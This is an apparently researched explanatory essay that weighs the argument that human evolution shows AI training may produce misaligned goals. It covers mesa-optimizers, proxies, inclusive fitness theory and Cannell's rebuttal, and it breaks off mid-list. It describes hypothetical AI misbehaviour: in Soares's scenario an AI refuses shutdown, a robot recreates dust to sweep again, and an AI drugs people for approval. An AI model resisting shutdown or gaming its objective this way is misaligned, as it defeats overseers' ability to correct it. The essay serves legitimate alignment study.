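# Are humans misaligned with evolution? Inclusive genetic fitness, human population success and the lesson for AI

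## What is claimed about evolution and human goals

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. People who expect the problem to be hard often point to human evolution. Natural selection shaped humans by one standard, how well they spread their genes, but humans ended up wanting food, sex, status, friendship and children. They have little interest in their genes as such, and many use contraception. Likewise, training an AI by some standard may not produce an AI that cares about that standard. Other people find this a strange example, because there are more than eight billion humans and the species seems to have spread its genes very well.

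Everyone in the dispute accepts that people use contraception and that the human population has reached eight billion. They disagree about which of these facts shows how well human goals match what evolution selected for, and about what either fact implies for AI.

### The vocabulary

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper describes a hypothetical AI agent that learns to find its way through mazes and gets one point in training if it reaches a door and nothing otherwise. Reaching doors is the outer objective, the standard by which a selection or training process keeps some candidates and discards others. The paper calls this the base objective. In human evolution, the outer objective is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, which the next part of this section defines.

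A mesa-optimizer is an agent that was produced by an optimization process and pursues goals of its own. "Mesa" is Greek for "below", as "meta" is for "above". Humans are the standard example. According to the essay *Willpower, Human and Machine*, evolution supplied only the author's hunger, and the author came up with the solution of opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. A neural network would also be a mesa-optimizer if, after training, it searched through possible plans and picked the one that best met a goal stored inside it. A bottle cap does its job well without being an optimizer, because a designer chose its shape to keep water in the bottle and the cap doesn't search for anything.

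Now suppose every door in the training mazes is red. An agent that heads for red things scores as well as one that heads for doors, so training may produce the agent that heads for red things. That would be inner misalignment, in which a process selects by one objective but produces an agent that pursues another. The usual human example is a couple who want sex and closeness but use contraception.

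Redness in the maze is a proxy, meaning something an agent wants that was correlated with the outer objective in the environment where the agent was formed. Sweetness is a proxy for humans because sweet food used to provide scarce calories. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a cleaning robot that wants to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, which gets the floors clean during training. If the robot is later able to scatter the dust again, it will do so in order to sweep the same floor twice.

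The last term is distribution shift, a change from the conditions in which an agent was selected or trained to different ones. The maze agent faces this shift when the doors are blue and some of the red objects are not doors. It still navigates well, but to the wrong thing. For humans, the shift came with ice cream, zero-calorie sweeteners and the contraceptive pill.

### Inclusive genetic fitness

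The simplest measure of an individual's evolutionary success is its number of offspring. But a gene variant can also spread by making its bearer help relatives, who carry many of the same variants. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the consequences in 1964. Inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) measures how far an individual's traits spread its genes through its own offspring and its effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness.

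Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which selection favours helping a relative:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring that the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring that the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which is roughly the chance that the relative inherited the same copy of a gene from a shared ancestor. For full siblings, *r* is one half. If a woman spends years helping her sister, has one child fewer as a result, and enables the sister to raise three more, then *rb* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and *c* is 1. Because *rb* exceeds *c*, selection favours a gene variant that inclines people to give such help. If the sister gained only one extra child, *rb* would be 0.5 and selection would act against the variant.

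A childless person has not necessarily failed by evolution's standard, since an aunt who helps raise her sister's children can do more to spread her genes than a mother who does little for her own. IGF also differs from a head count because it credits a person only for those of her relatives' children who exist because of her help. The woman in the example gets credit, at half weight, for three of her sister's children and none for the others, who would have been born anyway.

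A head count also leaves out relative fitness, which is reproductive success compared with the rest of the population. Selection depends on this comparison. *The Nature of Natural Selection* (Futuyma, 2004) describes natural selection as nothing more than a statistical difference in reproductive rate. Suppose ten people in a population of a hundred carry a gene variant. If everyone leaves twice as many descendants as it takes to replace them, the population grows to two hundred, with twenty carriers. The variant's share is still one in ten, so selection has not changed it. If the population instead shrinks to fifty while the carriers stay at ten, the variant's share doubles to one in five because its carriers had higher relative fitness.

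### How the claim developed

The claim began as a point about psychology in a 2007 blog post, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The title comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, whom the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes at more length. They reasoned that natural selection cannot tailor behaviour to an individual's particular situation. It can only leave people with adaptations, inherited traits that spread because they helped ancestors reproduce, and these keep operating in whatever situation people encounter. In Yudkowsky's example, taste buds directed people fifty thousand years ago to sugar and fat, which were scarce and vital. The same taste buds now direct people to chocolate, which can make them fat and leave them with fewer dates and children.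 Someone deliberately trying to maximize IGF would never eat a cookie unless they were starving.

Yudkowsky compares the taste bud to a screwdriver. A screwdriver's purpose exists only in its designer's mind, so the tool will not reshape itself to fit a different screw. Taste buds don't even have a designer. They exist because of a long history of ancestors who liked sugar, ate apples and had children.

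Hubinger and colleagues cautiously applied the idea to machine learning in 2019. In a footnote, they call evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but warn that the analogy will not survive intense scrutiny. They offer the decision not to have children as only "a possible example" of humans doing poorly on evolution's objective. Their more careful argument is that training scores an agent's behaviour, not the goal behind it, so any goal that produces the right behaviour in training will pass.

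Hubinger and colleagues also give two reasons why selection might produce a proxy instead of the real objective. First, a proxy can take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain just avoids stubbing it. Second, a proxy can have a shorter description. Early humans could not observe DNA, so the genome would have had to encode a model of DNA to give them a desire to spread it. A desire for food needs a much shorter description because humans can see and taste food. They note that this second reason depends partly on biology, since a genome specifies a brain only indirectly, while machine learning sets a network's parameters directly.

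By 2022 arguments about AI risk relied much more heavily on the example. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, listed reasons to expect that AI much smarter than humans would kill everyone, and several of them rest on evolution. Humans do not explicitly pursue IGF, although selection optimized for it hard, and MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of the same essay, describes this as what happened "in the only case we know about". Yudkowsky dates the alleged failure to a burst of new technology, including contraception, that upset many of the old regularities at once. This came after farming, which itself arrived some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year takeoff. He therefore grants that human behaviour served the outer objective tolerably well for most of human history.

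Yudkowsky attributes the break to a difference in how beliefs and goals are corrected. Somebody with a false belief makes wrong predictions and sooner or later suffers for them, so there is steady pressure towards accurate beliefs. A goal that has fit the outer objective in every situation so far is not corrected in this way, however far it would diverge in other situations. He concludes that abilities carry over to new situations better than alignment does.

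Nate Soares, MIRI's president, builds a scenario around the same conclusion in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities generalize to new situations but its alignment does not. In the scenario, an imaginary company called OpenMind trains its systems in games and simulations to follow instructions in English and to let operators switch them off. The training goes well, and the staff decide that alignment is easy. Then a system becomes able to master fields far outside its training, and it stops accepting shutdown even though its new skills still work. Evolution is Soares's "central analogy" for this. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, not for the sake of IGF, which they could not think about. Humans can think about IGF, but gaining that ability did not lead them to eat and mate for its sake, and they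 went on to invent condoms.

In 2025 the two of them put the argument before a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025), the leading example is now sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener. Selection favoured people who sought energy-rich food, but it did so through a liking for sweetness, and once people had enough control over their surroundings, they made something with the sweetness but without the energy. In the corresponding AI example, a system learns in training to win human approval and later finds that the surest way to get it is to drug people. The book also puts more stress than the earlier essays did on how hard it is to foresee which proxy will emerge. Nobody who knew only the rules of natural selection, for example, would have predicted the peacock's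 tail. The book's online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* and other critiques dispute this comparison.

### The argument and the main objection

These versions differ in confidence and emphasis, but they share a skeleton:

1. Natural selection kept or discarded gene variants in the human line according to their effect on inclusive genetic fitness.
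2. In this way it produced agents, human beings, who make plans and pursue goals.
3. What most humans want are proxies for IGF, and they keep wanting the proxies after they learn about evolution.
4. Once technology had changed the environment, pursuing the proxies no longer went reliably with high IGF.
5. AI training resembles natural selection in the respect that matters, which is that it selects behaviour by an outer objective and does not install a goal directly.

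Conclusion: a capable AI may end up pursuing something other than its outer objective, and the difference may show only after a distribution shift.

Hubinger and colleagues would say only that this outcome may occur, and one clear example is enough to show that something can happen. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the outcome by default. A single case of evolution producing general intelligence is weak evidence for that stronger claim, which is presumably why they both add the theoretical argument about beliefs and goals.

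None of the premises in the numbered argument requires evolution to want anything, so the argument works whether or not evolution has preferences or a utility function (a measure of what counts as better or worse). Jacob Cannell, the main critic of the argument, and a defender who writes as TechneMarke discussed this question in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. During the dialogue, TechneMarke stopped describing humans as misaligned with evolution, reasoning that evolution has no preferences about the long-run future. Similarly, a program that searches for faster chip layouts optimizes without having preferences about what happens to the world. TechneMarke proposed the term "selection-misaligned" for an agent that was selected for one thing but tries to achieve another. Cannell replied that any optimization process pushes the world in some direction, that this direction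 is its utility function, and that for evolution the direction is clearly fitness.

The main objection, which Cannell set out in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), is that humans pursued proxies for inclusive genetic fitness and became vastly more numerous than any other great ape. If humans did that well at what evolution selects for, the mismatch between what they want and genetic fitness did little damage, and the one known case is a success for alignment.

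### Three tests of alignment with evolution

Whether the objection works depends on what counts as being aligned with evolution, and the two sides use different tests without always saying so.

The motive test is whether people want to spread their genes. Soares relies on it when he writes that selection on apes did not make humans "optimize mentally for IGF", and again in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), which includes thought experiments about whether parents care that their children have genomes. The individual fitness test is whether people leave as many descendants and kin as their circumstances allow, whatever they want. TechneMarke used this test in their first reply to Cannell, arguing that humans obviously fail to maximize the relative frequency of their genes, given their opportunities. The abundance test depends only on how numerous the species is, and Cannell's objection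 relies on it.

A man who donates sperm every week for the money, and fathers dozens of children he never thinks about, does well on individual fitness but fails on motive. A woman who longs to found a great family, but spends her fertile years earning a fortune for it and then has one child, passes on motive but does poorly on individual fitness. Female orangutans in a shrinking forest may each raise as many young as the forest will support, but the species is still rare, so it passes the individual fitness test and fails on abundance. Orangutans also fail the motive test, because they cannot form the idea of genetic fitness. The same is true of every other nonhuman species, so failing that test is not remarkable in itself. Soares makes the narrower point that humans acquired the idea and their wants did not change.

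A species can also grow in number while its members have far fewer children than they could. Suppose that every couple in a population could raise six children but chooses to raise three, all of whom survive and have families of the same size. The population grows by half in each generation. After ten generations it is more than fifty times as large, even though every couple raised only half the children it could have.

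The individual fitness test is hard to apply because it depends on what a person could have done. Cannell points out that in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, so childless individuals prove little about whether selection worked. He adds that it makes no difference to evolution whether someone died young or chose not to have children. TechneMarke considers this distinction crucial because the choice reveals what the person was trying to do. They also disagree about Elon Musk. Cannell says Musk is on track for a very high IGF without consciously aiming at it, while TechneMarke asks how many children Musk could have had if he had seriously pursued sperm donation.

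Cannell prefers to judge alignment by outcomes because the goals in a human brain are a complicated mix of proxies that differs from person to person, and nobody can measure directly how well they line up with fitness. The world that people made while pursuing those goals can be measured, and Cannell argues that if it scores high on fitness, the misalignment cannot have mattered much so far. TechneMarke objects that technology gives people more power, which increases the population for a while regardless of what people want. On that view, a large population today is weak evidence of what people will do with their genes once they no longer need them to get everything else they want.

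## Evolutionary theory: what natural selection increases

The abundance test makes sense only if natural selection tends to produce large populations, and the individual fitness test only if it tends to produce organisms that leave as many descendants and kin as they can. Biologists have argued about both tendencies since the 1930s, and much of the argument depends on a few short equations.

### The Price equation

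George Price, an American population geneticist, published a very general description of selection in 1970. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, writes it like this:

Δ*p̄* = (1/*w̄*) × [Cov(*wᵢ*, *pᵢ*) + E(*wᵢ*Δ*pᵢ*)]

- *pᵢ* is the amount of some heritable trait that individual *i* has. For a single gene variant, it is the fraction of the individual's copies of that gene that are this variant.
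- *wᵢ* is the number of offspring that individual *i* leaves.
- *p̄* and *w̄* are the averages of these two quantities over the population, and Δ*p̄* is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next.
- Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring and negative if they tend to leave fewer.
- E means the average over all individuals, and Δ*pᵢ* is the difference between individual *i* and its offspring.

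The last term covers imperfect inheritance. If offspring match their parents on average, that term is zero, and the change in the trait equals the trait's covariance with offspring number, divided by the average offspring number.

Suppose that half of a population of 400 organisms that reproduce by copying themselves carry a certain variant. Carriers leave three offspring each and the others leave one. The average number of offspring is 2, and its covariance with carrying the variant is 0.5, so the variant's share rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from one half to three quarters. A direct count gives the same result, since 600 of the 800 offspring are carriers. If a drought then kills three quarters of the offspring in both groups, the average falls to 0.5 and the covariance to 0.125. The variant's share still rises by 0.25, even though the population has halved from 400 to 200.

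Anything that multiplies everyone's offspring by the same factor cancels out of the equation. A growing population and a collapsing one can therefore undergo the same evolutionary change. One commenter on *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization*, a post about relative fitness, wrote that absolute population growth is a concept from ecology, not evolutionary theory.

### Fisher's theorem

If evolution has an objective, average fitness seems like a natural candidate. In 1930 the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher stated a "fundamental theorem of natural selection", under which a population's average fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. Because a variance cannot be negative, the theorem seems to imply that average fitness never falls.

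For a population that reproduces in separate generations, the theorem is:

Δₚ*W̄* = *V*ₐ / *W̄*

*W̄* is the average fitness in the starting generation, and *V*ₐ is the additive genetic variance in fitness. *V*ₐ depends on what Fisher called the average effect of a gene variant, which is roughly how much fitness would change, on average, if a randomly chosen individual received one more copy of the variant. Adding up the average effects of all the variants an individual carries gives a prediction of its fitness, and *V*ₐ is the variance of these predictions across the population.

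The small *p* in Δₚ*W̄* stands for "partial", and a great deal hangs on it. For a single gene, the partial change is:

Δₚ*W̄* = 2 Σ (*P*ᵢ′ − *P*ᵢ) *β*ᵢ

*P*ᵢ and *P*ᵢ′ are the frequencies of variant *i* before and after selection, *β*ᵢ is its average effect in the starting generation, Σ sums over all the variants, and the 2 reflects the two copies of the gene that each individual carries. So the theorem gives the change in average fitness that would have occurred if every variant had kept its old average effect. In reality these effects often change. Fisher's presentation was obscure, and early readers thought he meant the total change, for which the theorem is false. In 1972 Price worked out that Fisher meant only the partial change.

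*Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* (Lehmann and Rousset, 2014) explains the gap with a simple model of a constant-size population in which each offspring has one parent. Average fitness, the number of surviving offspring per parent, is therefore one in every generation. But if fitness itself is the trait in the Price equation, the equation seems to predict that average fitness will rise by the variance in fitness. That prediction wrongly assumes that offspring inherit fitness unchanged. They inherit the genes of a successful parent, but they compete in a population where those genes have become more common, and the stiffer competition exactly cancels the gain.

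Birch rejects the claim that selection always pushes average fitness up and that only other causes push it back down. Selection changes how common each variant is, which often changes the variants' average effects, so selection causes part of the downward push too. One can save the claim by counting every such change as a change in the "environment", but then selection cannot act without changing the environment, and a claim about selection in a constant environment applies to almost nothing.

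### Four meanings of "fitness maximization"

Birch separates four claims that biologists make when they say that selection maximizes fitness. In the table, a phenotype is an organism's body and behaviour, as opposed to its genes.

| | When the population has settled | While it is still changing |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness of the population | A population is stable if and only if its average fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably drives average fitness upwards |
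| Fitness of each individual | A population is stable if and only if every organism has the fittest phenotype available to it | Selection reliably drives the population towards that state |

Theory alone establishes none of them. Both claims about average fitness hold in a simple model with a single gene, random mating, differences only in survival, and fitnesses that do not depend on how common each type is. If any of these assumptions fails, neither claim is guaranteed. In 1964 P. A. P. Moran built a model with two genes in which average fitness falls over time. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so a variant that helped a parent may be combined in the offspring with genes that make it less beneficial.

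One clear advantage of the claims about individuals is that they allow for conflict. In many contests each organism does the best it can, given what the others do, while the population as a whole does badly. But sickle-cell disease is a problem for these claims. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant resist malaria, people with two copies have severe anaemia, and people with none are vulnerable to malaria. Where malaria is common, one copy is best. When two people with one copy each have children, on average a quarter of the children get two copies and a quarter get none. The population therefore settles into a stable state in which many people lack the best phenotype.

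The biologist Peter Hammerstein's streetcar theory offers a partial answer. In this theory, an evolving population is like a streetcar. It makes temporary stops, such as the one in the sickle-cell case, that depend on genetic details, and mutations eventually move it on. At the final stop, every organism does the best it can, given what the others do. Birch accepts that this may happen, but only if the environment stays much the same for long enough and the right mutations occur. He cites Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who expect a population in a newly colonized niche to be near a short-term equilibrium but not a long-term one.

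Humans with contraceptives and supermarkets are in much the same position as a population in a new niche, so theory gives little reason to expect that they leave as many descendants as they could. This fits Yudkowsky's account, in which a burst of technology disrupted the old link between behaviour and fitness. But the same reasoning applies to a moth or a fish whose surroundings have changed quickly, so a shortfall in human fitness would not by itself show that general intelligence was the cause.

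Birch does not conclude that the four claims are false. Some traits come close to the best available. When a trait is nearly optimal, he suggests inferring that the special conditions that allow selection to optimize probably held while it evolved.

### Organisms that act as if they were maximizing fitness

Ecologists who study animal behaviour usually ask what an animal would do if it were trying to maximize its fitness, without waiting for such conditions to be checked, and they often predict its behaviour well. The same method works for plants. Wilson's review of Samir Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* gives the example of a cactus. It has no plans, but a biologist can make sense of its spines by treating it as an agent that uses them to pursue its goal of surviving.

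The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to put this practice on a mathematical footing. He writes down the problem that such an imaginary agent would face. There is a set of feasible phenotypes, and each has a score, which is the expected number of offspring relative to the population average. The agent's problem is to find the phenotype with the highest score. In 2002 Grafen proved four links between this problem and the Price equation:

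1. If every individual has the best feasible phenotype, there is no scope for selection, and no feasible alternative would spread if it appeared.
2. If all individuals fall short of the best phenotype by the same amount, there is no scope for selection yet, but a better phenotype would spread if it appeared.
3. If individuals differ in their scores, there is scope for selection, and the change in the frequency of every gene variant equals its covariance with the score.
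4. If there is no scope for selection and no feasible alternative would spread, every individual has the best feasible phenotype.

Here, "scope for selection" exists if some conceivable heritable trait would change in frequency, even one for which the population has no genes.

The 2002 proof left out social behaviour. In 2006 Grafen extended it to cases where organisms affect one another and found that the links still hold if the score is inclusive fitness. So if organisms act as if they were maximizing any single quantity, IGF is the best candidate, and people who use the evolution argument have picked the right measure. Grafen writes that the links support "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization".

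Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, sympathize with the project but doubt that it supports this expectation. An ecologist who assumes that animals maximize fitness is also assuming that evolution had a wide range of phenotypes to work with, and that genetics did not prevent the best of them from taking over, as it does in the sickle-cell case. Grafen's links are not evidence for either assumption, because they hold however narrow the range is, and in the sickle-cell case too. They would hold even if genetic obstacles were everywhere and hardly any organism came close to maximizing its fitness.

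Grafen calls the awkward cases exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte ask how he knows, given that genes very often interact. The success of research that assumes fitness maximization may show that these cases are rare, but then that success, rather than the links, justifies the assumption. Lehmann and Rousset point out that Grafen's proof for social behaviour requires the effects of different individuals' actions on fitness to add up. In a standard model of altruism, they multiply. One can still find a quantity that the organisms act as if they were maximizing, but it is a combination of logarithms with no clear biological meaning.

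According to Wilson, Okasha argues in his later book that biologists can often justify treating an evolved organism as an agent with goals, but that treating natural selection itself as an agent is much riskier and often leads to confusion. Participants in the alignment debate constantly treat it as one. Cannell, for example, calls evolution "a superhuman optimizer" in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, and suggests that a human mind aimed explicitly at IGF would probably have been a worse design. That may be so, but evolutionary theory doesn't justify assuming that evolution produced the best design.

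The first premise of the evolution argument holds despite these doubts. It requires only that selection kept or discarded gene variants according to their effect on IGF, not that selection maximized anyone's fitness.

### When selection makes a population larger

In 1962, the ecologist Robert MacArthur connected fitness with abundance by combining the genetics of selection with the ecology of crowding. He showed that selection can increase a population's equilibrium size, the number of individuals at which it stops growing. Selection maximizes this number if fitness depends on density (how crowded the population is) but not on frequency (how common each type is).

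*Feedbacks between ecology and evolution* (Lively, 2012) gives an example in which organisms live for one season and each leaves *b* − *aN* offspring, where *b* is the number it would leave without competition, *a* is its sensitivity to crowding, and *N* is the population size. The original type has *b* = 3 and *a* = 0.0002. At a population of 10,000, each organism leaves 3 − (0.0002 × 10,000) = 1 offspring, so the population stays the same size.

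Now a mutation appears that lowers *b* to 2.25 but halves *a* to 0.0001. Its carriers would breed more slowly than the original type in an empty habitat, but in the crowded one they leave 2.25 − 1 = 1.25 offspring each while the original type leaves one, so they spread. As they spread, the population grows to 12,500, where the new type also just replaces itself. At that density, individuals of the original type would leave only half an offspring each.

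The type that can sustain the larger population wins, because it can still grow at the density where its rival has stopped growing. As long as crowding works this way, each successful mutation of this kind makes the species more numerous.

Lively also tracks average fitness, which starts at one, rises while the mutation spreads, and returns to one as the population fills up. When he separates the effects of selection and crowding, the loss from crowding is almost equal and opposite to the gain from selection, with a slight delay. The mutation ends up producing a larger population instead of a higher average fitness. This gives some support to Cannell's use of head counts, because selection increases abundance under MacArthur's condition.

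But this result requires the environment to stay constant apart from the crowding, and food rather than space to limit the population. Lively reruns his model with the population fixed at 10,000, as it might be for animals competing for room on a rocky shore. The mutation still takes over, more slowly, but the population doesn't grow. *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution* discusses a version by the biologist Brian Charlesworth in which survival and fertility vary with age. The result can hold there if the population settles to a stable size, but selection may maximize the number of reproductive females, for example, instead of the total population. If crowding makes the population cycle or fluctuate chaotically, selection probably doesn't maximize any such number.

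In MacArthur's case, populations grow because a gene variant spreads. Most of the recent growth in the human population is not an example of his result, because farming and medicine raised the number of people the earth could support without new variants having to spread.

### When selection makes a population smaller

MacArthur's result fails when fitness depends on the traits of other members of the population. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Sotala, 2023) retells a textbook example that starts with bushes that produce plenty of fruit. Some of them evolve a trunk, which lets them shade their neighbours and take more of the water and nutrients. Growing a trunk uses energy that could have gone into fruit, but while trees are rare, what they take from the bushes more than makes up for it, so trees replace bushes. Once every plant is a tree, the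 trees shade one another and still use energy on their trunks, so they produce much less fruit and have fewer offspring than the bushes did.

TekhneMakre, Cannell's opponent in the dialogue about evolution and alignment, illustrated the point with two imaginary genes in a comment on Cannell's essay. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but every copy makes the whole species, carriers included, reproduce slightly less. Gene B makes its carriers reproduce slightly less than non-carriers, but every copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly more. Gene A spreads to everyone, even if the species then dies out, while gene B disappears, although it would have made the species more abundant.

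The harm makes little difference to the outcome. Suppose, for example, that 1% of a population of a million carry a variant like gene A, and that carriers always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1/99 and is multiplied by 1.1 each generation, so after *t* generations it is 1.1ᵗ/99. This passes one when *t* is a little over 48, so carriers outnumber non-carriers after 49 generations, which is about 1,200 years for humans at 25 years per generation.

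This calculation does not include population size. Suppose the variant's spread has halved the population to 500,000 by then. About 52% of the population, or 259,000 individuals, now carry the variant, compared with 10,000 at the start, so there are 26 times as many copies of it. "Evolution increases the number of gene copies" may therefore be true of the spreading variant and false of the species. A variant like gene B, with a 10% disadvantage, would fall from half the population to under 1% in about 44 generations, however much it helped everyone else.

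TekhneMakre adds a caveat that helps Cannell's argument. The example assumes that the environment can support only a fixed number of individuals, so one variant can gain only at another's expense. While a population is expanding into new space, selection comes closer to favouring whatever increases the number of gene copies. TekhneMakre thinks this never lasts long, because the species fills the space. But the human population has been growing for thousands of years, so the exception covers much of recorded history.

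Cannell replied in the same comment thread that gene A could fail in the long run because it is so successful. Selection also acts between groups and species, and organisms have evolved defences against genes that copy themselves at the expense of the whole, such as viral DNA that inserts itself into the genome. Another commenter thought that judging by relative frequency leads to absurd results, because a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten, all of them carriers, would get a perfect score. TekhneMakre answered that nearly all of selection's power comes from competition between variants within a population. The speed of selection favours this answer, since a variant like gene A can take over a population in some tens of generations, whereas selection between species has to wait for species to die out and be replaced. The ruinous gene's perfect score is absurd only if one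 assumes that selection is supposed to preserve species.

The imaginary genes also have an exact mathematical counterpart in Lehmann and Rousset's application of Hamilton's rule to neighbours. A variant spreads if *RB* > *C*, where *R* is relatedness, *B* is the benefit to neighbours and *C* is the cost to the carrier. A variant that spreads lowers average fertility if *B* < *C*. Both conditions can hold when *B* and *C* are negative, meaning that the "cost" is a gain and the "benefit" is a harm. Suppose that a variant raises its carrier's fertility by 10% (*C* = −0.1), lowers that of its neighbours by 30% (*B* = −0.3), and that relatedness is 0.1. Then *RB* is −0.03, which is greater than −0.1, so the variant spreads. When everyone has it, average fertility is 20% lower than before.

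Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, write the total change in average fitness as the sum of two terms. One is Fisher's additive variance, which is never negative. The other is the average change in each type's fitness as the mix of types changes. Average fitness falls when the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first. In one of their models, type A has a fitness of *V* − *ap*, where *p* is its share of the population, and type B has a constant fitness of *V*(1 − *s*). With *V* = 2, *a* = 1 and *s* = 0.25, A is fitter than B until it makes up half the population, so selection increases its share up to that point. Average fitness rises from 1.5 when A is very rare to a peak of about 1.56 when A is a quarter of the population, then falls back to 1.5 as A reaches a half.

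Frequency dependence can also make a species more abundant. Svensson and Connallon describe another model in which two types compete for food. If they eat completely different foods, each has an advantage when it is rare, selection keeps both, and the population can be twice as large as it would be with either type alone. So neither growth nor decline in a population is a reliable sign of selection, because the effect of selection on population size depends on whether the variants that spread happen to help or harm everyone else. People compete for land, mates and status, where one person's gain is often another's loss, so MacArthur's condition probably fits humans badly.

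### Whether fitness is the target

Sotala uses the bushes to question the first premise of the alignment argument. Selection favours different traits at different times, sometimes opposite ones, so he thinks it is misleading to say that selection was optimizing for fitness all along. In his view, selection targets traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

He illustrates this with a hobbyist who breeds peppered moths and prefers light ones. A variant called B1 makes moths lighter and a variant called B2 makes them darker. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of B1, 48 have one copy of each, and 16 have two copies of B2. The hobbyist breeds all 36 moths with two copies of B1, 36 of the 48 with one of each, and 8 of the 16 with two copies of B2. Each moth that breeds contributes 100 eggs or sperm cells. B1 goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and B2 goes from 80 copies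 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. B1's share rises from 60% to 67.5%.

The hobbyist wanted light moths, and the numbers 45 and 32.5 just measure how much he favoured them. If he had wanted dark moths, B2 would have had the higher fitness, so it would be odd to say that he was optimizing for fitness. Sotala points out that the arithmetic stays the same if birds do the choosing. In England, light moths were harder for birds to see until factory soot darkened the cities. Then dark moths did better, and when the air became cleaner, light ones did better again.

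His strongest example is a cycle in bacteria. Some strains make a toxin that kills their competitors and an antidote that protects themselves. Once these strains have taken over, all the bacteria are immune and making the toxin wastes energy, so strains without it do better. After the toxin has gone, making the antidote wastes energy too. When the bacteria no longer have the antidote, making the toxin gives an advantage again.

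One commenter on the post accepted nearly all of these facts but rejected Sotala's conclusion. The commenter argued that in the wild, the environment determines whether being light helps moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction explain which colour spreads. The hobbyist picks a colour first, and his choice determines which moths are fit, so the causes differ even though the same equations describe both cases.

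The commenter seems to be right. A naturalist who knows how well each colour hides a moth on sooty bark can predict which variant will spread before counting any offspring, and the same reasoning works for bacteria and bushes. Survival and reproduction are therefore more than a label for whatever won. Another commenter noticed that Sotala's redescription would work just as well on machine learning. At any moment, training can be described as targeting only whatever change to the network reduces the error on the current batch of data, yet hardly anyone concludes that the training had no overall objective.

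In his reply to the first commenter, Sotala accepted that behaviour which evolved because it increased fitness can continue when it no longer does so. He rejected the stronger claim that humans now do things completely divorced from what selection favoured, and that one should therefore expect an AI to depart just as far from its training. He argued that this claim requires evolution to have optimized consistently for a single coherent thing. The commenter compared the shifting traits to tactics that work early in the training of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and stop working when its opponents improve. Sotala replied that AlphaGo is always rewarded for winning, whereas the bacteria are more like a program that is rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

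But making a toxin is a tactic, and winning corresponds to leaving more descendants than the competition. That standard never reverses in the bacteria's cycle. Sotala does show that no particular trait was the target throughout human evolution, and that a species need not evolve in a constant direction even if the standard of relative success stays constant.

### Traits and molecules

Another dispute is about what has to spread. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its supporting material stress that people don't care about their genes as such. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) objects that this confuses two meanings of "gene". A molecular gene is a stretch of DNA, while a Mendelian gene is a unit of heredity, whatever it is made of. The essay argues that selection acts on Mendelian genes.

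The essay's evidence is that animals don't fill their cells with extra copies of their genome, even though DNA takes up so little of most animals' resources that they could make several extra copies per cell with almost no extra resources. If fitness were a matter of producing as many DNA molecules as possible, animals that did this should have taken over long ago. Instead, the extra copies lower fitness a little, because they use resources without producing more descendants. Human red blood cells even get rid of their nuclei, and all the DNA in them. The essay allows for some in-between cases, such as viruses and stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome. A commenter who disagreed with other parts of the essay agreed that selection doesn't favour an organism that sprays its DNA everywhere.

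The mathematics supports the distinction. In Grafen's version of the Price equation, *pᵢ* can be any number that offspring inherit by averaging their parents' contributions. Birch notes that *pᵢ* need not correspond to any actual set of genes, let alone to a count of molecules.

This makes the motive test somewhat easier to pass. A mother who has never heard of DNA but hopes her grandchildren will have her temper and her father's ear for music wants something close to what selection propagates. But she doesn't have to want those traits to become more common than other people's, and the Price equation tracks their share of the population.

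## Population counts: how successful humans are as a species

Selection doesn't reliably make a species more numerous, but humans became extremely numerous. Jacob Cannell's argument depends on that outcome, so population counts can support or undermine most of it.

### Cannell's argument step by step

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* starts from the result that people worried about AI fear most. An optimization process produces an agent with goals of its own, the agent takes over, and the world ends up worth almost nothing by the outer objective. With AI, a score of zero would mean human extinction. Cannell asks what happened when evolution produced human intelligence:

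1. Evolution's outer objective is something like fitness. For a whole species, Cannell measures it by the number of copies of the genes that define the species.
2. A typical great ape species gets a score of 1, which he regards as a mild success.
3. On this scale humans score more than four orders of magnitude higher, which means above 10,000.
4. For about the last 10,000 years human brains have done most of the reshaping of the world, and they did it in pursuit of proxies for fitness.
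5. If the proxies had come badly apart from fitness, all that reshaping should have lowered the score. The score rose enormously.
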